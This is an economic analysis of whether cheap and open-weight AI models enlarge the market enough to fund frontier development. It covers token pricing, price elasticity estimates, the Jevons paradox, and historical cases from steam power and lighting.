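# Whether cheaper AI models speed up frontier development by enlarging the market

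## How could cheaper AI models speed up work on the most capable ones?

A large language model is software, trained on very large amounts of data, that answers requests in text or computer code. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest capability available and are usually called frontier developers. They fund this expensive work with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers later. Other companies sell slightly less capable models at far lower prices, or give them away. These cheaper models could slow frontier development by taking the revenue that funds it, but they could also speed it up if they bring in so many new customers and uses that frontier developers end up with more money than before.

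Cheaper models might seem likely to harm work on the most capable ones, because they sell for so much less. According to Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, a million tokens of output from Anthropic's Fable model cost $50 in July 2026. (A token is the unit of text sellers charge by, about three quarters of a word.) The same amount from GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $4.40. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a similar discount across the market, with models that anyone can download costing about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. The discount is smaller among the most capable models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists a downloadable model that scores two points below Fable 5 on a broad index of benchmarks, at 30% of the price.

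Some buyers have already switched to cheaper models. Coinbase's chief executive said in June that the cryptocurrency exchange had halved its AI spending by steering employees to Chinese models, Gordon reports. When the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of corporate requests, and that the other 5% "may go to OpenAI or Anthropic" (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*).

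Many investors and economists still expect cheap models to be good for the industry. Morgan Stanley's *Buying the AI Infrastructure Dip* (2026) calls the Chinese models a legitimate competitive threat but argues that efficient models will raise total demand for computing. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, says that companies respond to cheaper tokens by automating more work, and so spend more in total (Rogelberg, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, 2026). According to figures from the consultancy Bain in the same article, the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number consumed grew by 450%. Lower prices may not explain all of that growth, because Bain's analysts also point to customers upgrading to newer models and to AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and use more tokens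 per request.

These optimists are mostly talking about usage, total spending or demand for chips, none of which is a frontier developer's income. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports a finding by Citadel Securities that overall AI spending is rising as token costs fall, and takes this to mean higher eventual profits "for labs or any company providing the computing firepower". Those profits could therefore go to computing providers instead of labs. The research firm MacroMicro argues that total demand for computing is safe, but that frontier developers' ability to charge a premium will weaken.

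### Who trains the models, who serves them and who buys

Demirer and colleagues describe the business market as a supply chain. Creators train the models, and inference providers run the trained models to answer customers' requests. Some providers are general cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, and others, such as Together AI and Groq, specialize in AI. Aggregators such as OpenRouter, whose public usage data many researchers rely on, pass each request on to one of many providers. One company can play several of these roles. Google trains models and serves them from its own cloud, while Anthropic sells its Claude models both directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Demirer and colleagues count 43 creators in their data at the start of 2025 and 85 at the end, while the number of inference providers grew from 27 to 90.

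Most of the new creators specialize in open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers produced by training that determine how it responds. A creator can keep them secret, as Anthropic does with Claude, or publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model or sell access to it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes it as the largest open model in the world. People often loosely call such models open-source, although none of the sixteen notable releases that Mozilla examined came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The missing information makes little difference to competition, because a seller can run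 the model without it.

Businesses mostly buy access to AI models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to a model and receive its answers. The seller charges by the token, and the rate depends on the kind of token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the current rates for the company's best widely available model as $8 per million tokens of new input, $40 per million tokens of output, and $0.20 per million tokens of input stored from an earlier request. A request with 10,000 tokens of new input and 2,000 of output therefore costs 16 cents. The same request costs a fifth of a cent on GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model.

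The cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens a model needs, which can differ between models. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* cites measured average costs per task of $2.75 for Fable, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model. The ratios between these costs are close to the ratios between the models' token prices.

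Individuals more often pay a monthly subscription or use a free tier, so their usage can grow without increasing the company's revenue. A subscriber who doubles her usage within the plan's limits costs more to serve but pays nothing extra. On a free tier, the company covers the cost of every token in the hope of a later sale or other income.

Training is a fixed cost, which the company pays before the first sale and which doesn't depend on how many customers the model attracts. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, puts the cost of training at $1 million to $400 million per model. Inference is a cost per use, because each token takes some chip time, memory and electricity. Market size matters so much because a larger market spreads the training cost over more tokens. If a model serves 10 trillion tokens over its life, a $400 million training bill adds $40 per million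 tokens, as much as the output price of Fable 5.2. At 100 trillion tokens, roughly what OpenRouter handled for all models together in 2025, it adds $4 per million.

### From price to capability in five links

For a cheap model to speed up frontier development by enlarging the market, five things have to happen in turn.

1. A lower price leads to more usage, meaning more tokens consumed. This link breaks if buyers already had all they wanted, or if something other than price was holding them back.
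2. More usage leads to more spending, meaning what buyers pay for those tokens. It breaks if usage grows by a smaller factor than the one by which the price falls.
3. More spending leads to more gross profit for frontier developers, which is their revenue minus the cost of serving customers, before the cost of training and research. It breaks if the extra money goes to rival developers, cloud companies and chipmakers.
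4. Gross profit, or the expectation of it, leads to more investment in frontier models. It breaks if investors think that rivals will match the next model before it has paid for itself.
5. More investment leads to more capable models. It breaks if the money runs into shortages of chips, electricity or skilled people, or if extra research spending buys little improvement.

Each link needs its own evidence, because customers can get more out of AI without paying more for it. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a September 2026 conference said open models and price cuts were helping them rein in costs while they got as much or more from the technology. In that case, the first link may hold while the second fails.

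The third link depends on whether a cheap model's sales come from market expansion or business stealing. Market expansion is demand that would not have existed at the old price, from new customers or from new uses by existing ones. Business stealing is sales won from rival products. Coinbase's halved bill looks like business stealing. Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found an early example of market expansion, in which two of Google's Gemini models added usage on OpenRouter without any obvious loss to other models. But even market expansion helps a frontier developer only if some of the new demand reaches it, for instance because a company that began with a cheap model later uses an expensive one for harder problems.

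At the fourth link, expectations can matter more than current profit. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recoup a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If he is right, a developer could lose more from a cheap rival arriving two months sooner than from that rival being somewhat cheaper. Expectations can also encourage investment. Morgan Stanley forecasts that capital spending by the five largest American technology companies will rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to about $1.4 trillion in 2028, and attributes the rise to their confidence that the spending will pay off.

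The capability response is how much frontier models improve when developers spend more on them, and it is the hardest part of the chain to see from outside. Morgan Stanley names electricity, labor and building permits as limits on new data centers, though it considers them a "speed bump". Also, while chips are scarce, those used to serve customers are unavailable for training, so a surge in usage could temporarily crowd out the work it is supposed to fund.

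### Why the price fell

A price can fall for three quite different reasons, and the buyer, who sees only the lower price, often can't tell them apart.

Serving models may have become cheaper. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 at half the price of their predecessors or less, and credited the lower prices to better inference and better reuse of stored input. Model design also matters. The Economist points to the "mixture of experts" technique, which activates only the part of a model that is relevant to a request. Chinese developers have used it extensively, partly because American export controls leave them short of chips.

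Competition may instead have cut the seller's margin. Gordon writes that Chinese companies are willing to give up profit to win market share. Frontier developers undercut one another too. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes a price war in which Anthropic priced its new models 20% below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is hard to tell from the price list how much of that cut came out of Anthropic's margin and how much came from cheaper serving.

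The remaining possibility is that somebody has published the model's weights. A company that hosts an open-weight model has no training costs to recover. One executive quoted by Gordon says its only costs are "GPUs and energy" (GPUs are the chips that run the models). Hosts compete with one another and with the model's creator. The Economist found that in July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price", because closed sellers must compete with their prices anyway. A company may still have good reason to publish its weights. Axios reports that Nvidia is expanding its family of open models, betting that this will increase sales of its chips.

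How a price cut affects a frontier developer's profit depends on why the price fell. Suppose the developer sells a million tokens for $40 and spends $10 on serving them, for a gross profit of $30, and the price then halves to $20. If it halved because serving became twice as efficient, the developer makes $15 per million tokens and has to sell twice as many to earn the same gross profit. If a rival forced the cut and serving still costs $10, the developer makes $10 per million and has to sell three times as many. If the customer switches to an open-weight model on another company's servers, the developer makes nothing on those tokens, however many the customer uses, and any gain has to come from other work.

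### Elasticity and the Jevons paradox

The price elasticity of demand for tokens is the percentage by which the number bought rises when the price falls by 1%. For example, if a cinema lowers its ticket price by 1% and sells 2% more tickets as a result, the elasticity is 2. If it sells only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5, and the cinema takes in less money than before. A price cut raises revenue only if the elasticity is above about 1.

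Nearly everyone who expects cheap AI to enlarge the market invokes the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that although steam engines needed less coal than before for the same work, Britain was burning more coal because people had found so many new uses for the cheaper power. The paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it, because demand grows enough to outweigh the saving. In AI, the resource is computing (chip time and electricity) and the product is tokens. Suppose an improvement lets the same chips produce twice as many tokens. Total chip use rises only if buyers more than double their token use. Tripling it would require 50% more chips than before, while increasing it by half would require 25% fewer.

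Jevons's point was about how much coal Britain burned, and it implies nothing in particular about coal sellers' income. Commentators often stretch the idea. Mills states it as the rule that people use more of a resource when technology makes it cheaper, which is true of almost anything on sale. Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models* presents it as a claim that total spending on the resource can rise.

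The amount of computing used and the income from tokens move together in one special case, when the price of a token falls in the same proportion as the computing needed to produce it. They stop moving together when competition lowers the price. If a price war halves the price of tokens and usage rises by 50%, with each token taking as much computing as before, the industry needs 50% more chips but buyers spend 25% less on tokens. Nvidia could do very well in that market while the companies that train the models do badly.

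## When does a lower price raise spending, and when does it raise profit?

A price cut costs the seller money on every token that customers were already buying, and the seller recovers it only if they buy enough additional ones. To calculate how many are enough, economists often assume that the price elasticity is the same at every price, which gives a simple formula for demand:

Q = A p^(−e)

The quantity sold is Q = A p^(−e), where p is the price, e is the elasticity and A is a constant that stands for everything else that affects demand, such as customers' incomes and product quality. Spending is price times quantity, so it equals A p^(1−e). When the price changes by a factor of k (0.5 for a 50% cut), spending changes by a factor of k^(1−e), so a price cut raises spending only if e is above 1.

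| Elasticity | Usage after a 50% cut | Spending after a 50% cut | Usage after a 90% cut | Spending after a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | down 13% | 6.3 times | down 37% |
| 1.0 | 2 times | unchanged | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | up 15% | 16 times | up 58% |
| 2.0 | 4 times | 2 times | 100 times | 10 times |

Usage grows in every row, including the one where spending falls. At an elasticity of 0.8, customers use more than six times as many tokens after a 90% price cut and pay 37% less for them. Deep cuts also magnify small differences in elasticity. Elasticities of 0.8 and 1.2 are hard to tell apart in noisy data, but after a 90% cut, spending is two and a half times as high at 1.2 as at 0.8. Published estimates for AI differ by much more. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic (e below 1). In *Will AI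 Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) gets 4.3 from one set of business spending data by attributing all the growth in usage to price.

### The stricter test for gross profit

Gross profit depends on the reason for the price cut as well as on the elasticity. Suppose a developer sells 100 million tokens a day at $10 per million, and serving them costs $4 per million. The table compares two cases in which the price falls to $7. In the first, a cheap rival forces the cut. In the second, serving becomes 30% cheaper and the developer lowers its price in proportion. The elasticity is 1.2 in both cases.

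| | Before | A rival forces the price down | Serving becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $7 | $7 |
| Serving cost per million tokens | $4 | $4 | $2.80 |
| Tokens sold per day | 100 million | 153 million | 153 million |
| Customers' spending | $1,000 | $1,074 | $1,074 |
| Total serving cost | $400 | $614 | $430 |
| Gross profit | $600 | $460 | $644 |

When the rival forces the price cut, usage rises by 53% and spending by 7%, but gross profit falls by 23%. Customers pay $74 a day more, while the developer spends $214 a day more on serving the model. All the extra revenue, and some of the developer's former profit, goes to the suppliers of chips, electricity and data centers.

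The developer has to sell twice as many tokens to get back to $600, because it now earns $3 per million instead of $6. A 30% price cut doubles sales only if the elasticity is about 1.94. At a price of $5, the developer earns $1 per million and needs six times its old sales, which requires an elasticity of about 2.6. At $4, it earns nothing no matter how much it sells.

For a small price cut with unchanged serving costs, gross profit rises only if the elasticity is above p / (p − c), where p is the price and c is the serving cost. This threshold equals one divided by the gross margin, the share of revenue left after serving costs. A developer with a 60% margin, as in the example, needs an elasticity above 1.67, and one with a 40% margin needs more than 2.5. In 2027, Tunguz plans to watch whether the gross margins of frontier developers stay above 40%.

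A developer benefits much more from a price cut when its serving costs have also fallen. If it lowers the price by the same percentage as the cost, it still keeps 60 cents of every dollar, so gross profit rises by the same 7% as spending, and any elasticity above 1 is enough to raise both. If it instead lowers the price by the dollar amount saved, a cut of $1.20 to $8.80, it still earns $6 per million tokens, so any growth in usage raises gross profit.

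The cost of serving a model can also rise, because more usage increases demand for chips. Tunguz reports that rents for AI chips at specialist cloud companies rose 48% over the past year, although he thinks developers' efficiency gains have lowered the cost per token faster than rents have raised it.

### One company's price cut and everyone's

When only one company cuts its price, it attracts new demand and also wins customers from its rivals. Demand for its product is therefore more elastic than demand across the whole market, where customers switching between sellers don't add to the total.

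Suppose ten developers each sell 100 million tokens a day, and the market's elasticity is 1.2. If all ten cut their prices by 1%, each sells about 1.2 million more tokens. If only one does, the average price in the market falls by 0.1%, which still adds about 1.2 million tokens of demand, and the developer also takes sales from the other nine. If it takes 3.8 million tokens from them, its sales rise by 5%, and its own elasticity is 5.

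This can give a developer a reason to start a price war that lowers every developer's profit. With the same $10 price and $4 serving cost, a developer facing an elasticity of 5 can increase its gross profit by 41% by cutting its price to $9. If the other nine developers then match the cut, its sales grow only as fast as the market, and its gross profit ends up 5% lower than before the cut. Jevons, in *The Coal Question*, cites a "maxim of trade" that a large business at a low rate of profit earns more than a small business at a high one. That is good advice for a merchant whose competitors don't change their prices, but if they match his cut, it works only if demand in the whole market responds strongly enough.

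When one model gets cheaper, a researcher can measure the elasticity of demand for that model, but can't use the result to predict how a general fall in prices would change the industry's revenue.

### New customers, heavier use and time

Jevons treated an industry's coal consumption as the number of works, such as furnaces, multiplied by the average tons of coal each one burned. He argued that better furnaces would each burn less coal, but that the higher profits would lead people to build so many more that total consumption would rise. Token use is likewise the number of customers multiplied by the average number of tokens each one uses.

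A developer would usually prefer the growth to come from new customers, because it may be able to charge them a different price. When a rival forces the price down to $7 in the example, the developer earns $300 a day less on the 100 million tokens it was already selling and $160 more from the additional 53 million. If all the additional tokens went to new customers, and only they paid the lower price, gross profit would rise to $760 a day. A developer can attempt this by selling a cheap small model alongside an expensive one. This might work because, according to *State of AI*, hobbyists flock to cheaper models while businesses with critical tasks accept high prices. But existing customers may move to the cheap model too. If the additional use comes from existing customers, the developer can hardly offer them the lower price without earning less on what they were already buying.

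New uses tend to appear once the price falls below some threshold. Jevons's example is Thomas Savery's early steam engine, which wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so it burned almost no coal. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same mechanism in AI, where a lower price per token makes workloads worthwhile that were too expensive before. Heavier use by existing customers can be just as important for a while. In *Elastic Expectations*, an analysis for Citadel Securities, Flight (2026) found that AI spending per employee rose 49% in July 2026 among the top-spending 1% of firms and 9% at the median firm.

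Both kinds of growth take time, so the long-run elasticity is usually higher than the short-run one. *The World's Appetite for Light* (Tsao, Waide and Saunders, 2008) notes that nearly all studies of how energy use responds to efficiency cover months or years, when people barely change how they use a service, whereas radically new uses take decades to emerge. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) describes another obstacle in nineteenth-century Britain, where gas light became cheap but the cost of installing pipes kept many households from using it. That changed in the 1890s, when gas companies introduced coin-operated meters. Similarly, a business may have to rebuild its software and reorganize the work before it can use a cheaper AI model for a new purpose.

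A price cut can therefore reduce spending at first and increase it later. If the elasticity is 0.8 in the first year and 1.5 after several years, halving the price initially cuts spending by 13% but eventually raises it to 41% above its original level. A developer with large fixed bills has to survive the initial drop to benefit from the later increase.

### The price of a finished task

Flight argues that demand should depend on the cost of completing a useful piece of work, which doesn't always follow the price per token. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) cites earlier research by Chen and colleagues that compared what models cost to run on various tasks. In about a third of 336 comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more, mainly because of the number of tokens models use to reason before they answer. In an example from *MALBO* (2025), a set of benchmarks cost more to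 run with Alibaba's Qwen-3 than with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, although Qwen's tokens were cheaper.

Failed attempts cost money too. Moon gave several models the 30 problems of a 2026 American mathematics competition and divided each model's total bill by its number of correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 problems at 2.5 cents per correct answer, and Anthropic's Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents each. Terra is a much better bargain unless the last two answers are worth a lot. For harder work, the failure rate can matter more. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that an AI agent given only the original description of one software bug fixed it 47% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 99% of the time at higher effort. At 47%, a buyer pays for about two attempts per fix, plus the cost of checking which ones worked.

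Confusing the price of a token with the price of a task can make demand look elastic when customers have not responded to price at all. Suppose the price of a token halves, but newer models use three times as many tokens on each task. The price of a task then rises by 50%. If customers keep doing the same number of tasks, token use triples and spending rises by half. Someone who sees only token data would calculate an elasticity of about 1.6 and wrongly conclude that cheaper tokens had enlarged the market.

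Token use can also grow much faster than spending when agents reread more material, because stored input is priced far below output. In the coding tasks of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, stored input that the agent read again made up about 90% of the tokens at low effort, but only 27% of the bill at the prices of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Output was under 4% of the tokens and more than half of the bill.

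Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best models on those benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18. The price a customer pays therefore falls rapidly if they keep doing the same work, but may rise if they always use the latest model.

Economic historians faced the same problem with artificial light. People buy candles, gas and electricity to get light, and each generation of lamps produced more light from the same energy. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) estimated that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century.

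### Steam, light and computer chips

The histories of steam power and artificial light are long enough to show how total spending changed as prices fell. The spending figures below for Britain are prices multiplied by quantities from two historical studies.

| | Fall in price | Growth in use | Total spending | Source of prices and quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power, 1800 to about 1910 | 80% | 276 times | 54 times | Crafts |
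| Artificial light, 1800 to 1900 | 97% | 580 times | 18 times | Fouquet and Pearson |
| Artificial light, 1900 to 2000 | 99% | 74 times | down 26% | Fouquet and Pearson |

Jevons's own example was coal. He reports that steam engines became at least ten times as efficient in under a century. He also reports that Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds while their total coal consumption rose tenfold, so their iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Jevons doesn't say how much they spent on coal, but their spending must have risen unless the price per ton fell by at least 90%, and he was very worried that coal would become more expensive.

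Spending on steam power in Britain rose as its price fell. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, collected estimates of the annual cost of one horsepower, including coal, labor and the engine. This cost fell from £20.40 in 1800 to £4 in 1910, while installed steam power grew from 35,000 horsepower in 1800 to 9.7 million in 1907. These figures imply that annual spending on steam rose from about £0.7 million to £39 million, while the British economy grew roughly ninefold by Crafts's growth rates. The spending totals are rough because the costs are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal.

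Attributing all of that growth to the price would give an elasticity of nearly 3.5, which is certainly too high. Between 1800 and 1830 the annual cost of a horsepower didn't change in Crafts's figures, yet installed power more than quadrupled. A in the formula was rising because the economy was growing and manufacturers had more work for engines to do. A also rises in AI when models improve while their prices fall.

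Light in twentieth-century Britain is the clearest case of use growing heavily without spending growing too. During the nineteenth century, the inflation-adjusted price of light in Britain fell from £8,000 to £250 per million lumen-hours (a lumen-hour is a standard quantity of light), and use grew so much that spending rose 18-fold. In the twentieth century the price fell further, to £2.50, and use grew 74-fold, but spending dropped by about a quarter. Average income rose more than fivefold over the same century, so light took a far smaller share of it. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* puts the price in 2023 at £2.15.

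Fouquet and Pearson tried to separate the effect of price from that of income. They estimate that the price elasticity was about 1.2 until the mid-nineteenth century, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, and has been between 0.4 and 0.8 since about 1920. They argue that good lighting first made new activities possible at night, such as work, study and socializing, and that people responded less to further price cuts once those activities were ordinary. They warn that their statistical methods may have affected the results, and they discarded some implausible estimates of the effect of income, but the broad change is visible in the raw figures.

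At an elasticity of 0.5, the hundredfold fall in price during the twentieth century would by itself have multiplied usage by 10 and cut spending by 90%. Growth in income and population made up for most of that loss. An industry can therefore sell much more every decade and still depend on its customers getting richer to keep its revenue steady.

Using data from three centuries and six continents, Tsao and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They found that the price and income elasticities were both close to 1, so societies spent a roughly constant share of their income on light, about 0.7%. But within their margin of error, that share could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.3%, and the quantities of light in their data differ by a factor of more than 100,000. A single elasticity can fit such a wide range well and still miss a large change within one country. The history of lighting is a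 good reason to doubt that an elasticity measured for AI now will hold after prices fall another tenfold.

The evidence for computer chips is less direct. Crafts cites estimates by the economists Oliner and Sichel that producers of information and communications technology accounted for 1.4% of American business output in 1974–1990 and 2.5% in 1996–2001. Computer prices fell quickly throughout, so purchases must have grown by more than enough to offset the lower prices. The figures combine computers, software and telecommunications equipment, so they don't show whether spending on processors and memory chips followed the same pattern. Tunguz considers processors the closest parallel to AI so far. He writes that standard chips became cheap while each new leading generation enlarged the market in dollars. If he is right, much of the growth in spending came from better products rather than from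 cheaper old chips.

Leading suppliers may struggle to keep their share of a market even when total spending grows quickly. By Crafts's figures, British spending on steam power rose about ninefold between 1800 and 1850. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* puts the annual cost of running engines from Boulton & Watt, James Watt's firm, and from one of its main competitors at £24 to £25 per horsepower. By the 1840s both makers faced stiff competition from the compound engine, which cost a little under £15 per horsepower to run each year.

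## How strongly does the use of AI respond to price?

A seller could measure the price elasticity by charging randomly chosen customers different prices for the same model and comparing how many tokens each group used. Outside researchers usually can't run this experiment, so they study prices that sellers set for their own reasons. Their published estimates range from about 0.06 to 6.8. Much of this spread comes from differences in what they compared, rather than disagreement about how buyers behave.

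The lowest estimate comes from comparing prices and usage across different models. *State of AI* reports that on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. But sellers charge more for better models, and buyers prefer them, so this comparison can understate how much a model's usage would grow if its own price fell.

### Many hosts for one model

Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. The weights are identical, so price differences between hosts can't reflect differences in the model. The prices also change often enough to study. Hosts of open-weight models changed their prices in 10.5% of weeks, weighted by usage, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Hosts that start or stop offering a model add further variation.

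The data consist of 32,539 daily records from OpenRouter, each giving the tokens that one host served for one model. The preferred equation is, in simplified form:

log Q = −e log p + (host's performance) + (model on that day) + (host of that model)

Q is the host's token count, p is its price and e is the elasticity. Performance covers the host's speed, the delay before its answer begins and the longest request it accepts. The term for each model on each day removes the effect of anything that made the model more popular that day, such as a good review. The term for each pairing of host and model removes the effect of lasting advantages, such as a host's reputation. So e measures how a host's usage changes when its price falls relative to other hosts of the same model.

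| What the comparison holds fixed, besides performance | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| The model on each date, and the host of each model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The estimate doubles when the comparison stays within the same model, so differences in quality between models had masked about half of the response to price. The standard error is 0.22, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.54. Across that range, the effect on a host's revenue of halving its price could be anything from a 20% fall to a 45% rise, with a central estimate of an 8% gain. Demirer and colleagues call these elasticities preliminary in their abstract.

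Demirer and colleagues nevertheless conclude fairly firmly that the Jevons paradox probably doesn't operate across the whole market in the short run. In their model tokens sell at cost, so the paradox requires a market elasticity above 1. The elasticity for a single host is 1.11, which is barely above 1 and includes tokens the host wins from other hosts. If half of the additional tokens came from competitors, the elasticity of the whole market would be about 0.56, and halving every host's price would cut total spending by 26%. They didn't measure this share, but it could be large because some models have more than 20 hosts.

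OpenRouter's routing program, which considers price among other things, chooses the host for customers who don't pick one themselves. Part of the estimated elasticity of 1.11 may therefore reflect the program's rules rather than customers' choices. If busy hosts raise their prices, the estimate is biased in the other direction, because high prices then coincide with high demand and buyers look less sensitive than they are. Demirer and colleagues found a similar problem with speed. Faster service went with slightly lower usage, probably because hosts slow down when they are busy. Leaving the performance measures out of the equation hardly changed the price elasticity.

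A more serious reason to think 1.11 could be too low is that the equation captures only how usage moves with prices from day to day. Demirer and colleagues accept that a Jevons effect could appear over longer periods, and they consider the huge growth in token use consistent with one. Their estimate therefore overstates the whole market's response, because it includes switching, but it may also understate the long-run response, and nobody knows which error is larger.

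### How quickly buyers react

Closed models are harder to study because their prices rarely change. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) combines each developer's models into groups, which was necessary to get useful variation, and estimates an elasticity of 0.78, or 1.10 under another assumption about market size.

The most recent estimates, from December 2026, are in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* by Zhang, Zhang and Xu. The paper uses up to 138 weeks of OpenRouter data and treats each release of a model as a separate product. Comparing the market shares of 261 releases, after adjusting for capability, speed and other features, gives a price elasticity of about 0.7. Zhang, Zhang and Xu think this is probably too low, since expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss.

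Zhang and colleagues also tried to use a natural experiment. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models at about a tenth of its competitors' prices, which should have put the most pressure on the most expensive models. But the competitors barely changed their posted prices. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation for every other eight-week period in their data, they got similar answers, mostly between 0.49 and 0.85. The result came from comparing expensive models with cheap ones, as before, and had little to do with DeepSeek's arrival.

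A better test is to track a model's market share after its own developer changes the price. The response is slow, because only about 12% of buyers reconsider their choice of model in a given week. By that estimate, 12% of the full response has happened after one week, 40% after four weeks and 78% after twelve. Allowing for the delay, Zhang and colleagues estimate a full elasticity of 0.87, with a 95% range of 0.36 to 1.49, compared with about 0.1 if only the first week is measured.

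Developers' profit margins suggest a higher elasticity. As the previous section explained, a small price cut raises gross profit only if the elasticity is above one divided by the gross margin. A developer that has found its most profitable price should be at that threshold. Zhang and colleagues observed a median gross margin of 73%, which implies an elasticity of about 1.4. The implied elasticity for a single model is about 1.8 if the developer also accounts for the customers a price cut would take from its other models.

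An elasticity below 1 would be strange for a profit-maximizing developer, because the developer could raise its price and collect more revenue while serving fewer tokens. The margin is therefore some evidence that the estimates of 0.7 and 0.87 are too low. This evidence is weak if developers keep prices below the most profitable current level to win customers early, because the elasticity then can't be inferred from their margins.

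All of these figures apply to one model competing with others. Zhang and colleagues work with market shares and remove anything that affects every model in the same week, including growth in total usage. Even if a single model's elasticity is 1.8, the elasticity of the whole market could easily be below 1.

### The discount on GPT-5.6

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI released three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable; GPT-5.6 Terra, in the middle; and GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest. From July 27 to August 14, Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter, while Sol stayed at full price. The discount was large enough to show up clearly in the usage data.

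On July 30 OpenAI also cut its own list prices, by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) gives Luna's new list price as $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. With the half-price offer also applied, Luna cost 90% less than at its release and Terra 60% less.

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily usage during the offer with the period from July 8 to July 26. Use of Terra rose 5.6 times and use of Luna 13.8 times, while Sol rose only 1.11 times. Dividing the logarithm of the growth in usage by the logarithm of the fall in price gives an elasticity:

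Terra: log 5.6 / log 2.5 ≈ 1.9

Luna: log 13.8 / log 10 ≈ 1.1

The 2.5 and the 10 are the factors by which the two prices fell. The spending figures assume that customers' mix of input and output stayed the same. The last two rows of the table show the results if usage would have doubled even without the price cuts.

| | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Price, compared with before | 40% | 10% |
| Daily usage, compared with before | 5.6 times | 13.8 times |
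| Implied elasticity | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Spending, compared with before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Elasticity if usage would have doubled without the discount | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Spending in that case, compared with no discount | up 12% | down 31% |

Taken at face value, both discounts raised spending, though Luna's customers paid only 1.4 times as much for nearly 14 times as many tokens.

The doubling is plausible because the models were new. They had been out for 18 days when the offer began, and the earlier period includes the day before their release. New models normally gain users for several weeks while developers build them into their software, which is why Zhang and colleagues start tracking a model's decline in its fourth week. Sol is the best available check because OpenAI released it on the same day, and its use grew by only 11%. If Terra and Luna would also have grown by 11% without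 the offer, their elasticities would be 1.8 and 1.1, almost the same as before. But Sol is an imperfect comparison because OpenAI made it faster on July 30, according to the company's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, and some customers may have moved from Sol to the discounted Terra.

The July 30 price change matters less. Both models were half price for the first three days, so the average discount over the whole offer was smaller than the discount used in the table. Averaging the logarithm of the price over all 19 days raises Terra's elasticity to about 2.0 and Luna's to about 1.3.

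Many of the additional tokens may have come from competitors, though the changes in market share don't prove it. Terra and Luna together went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter. Other developers lost 5.3 percentage points of market share and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain in share came from outside OpenAI. But the other models would have lost share even if Terra and Luna had attracted only new work and every other model had sold exactly as much as before. Usage of other developers' models rose slightly.

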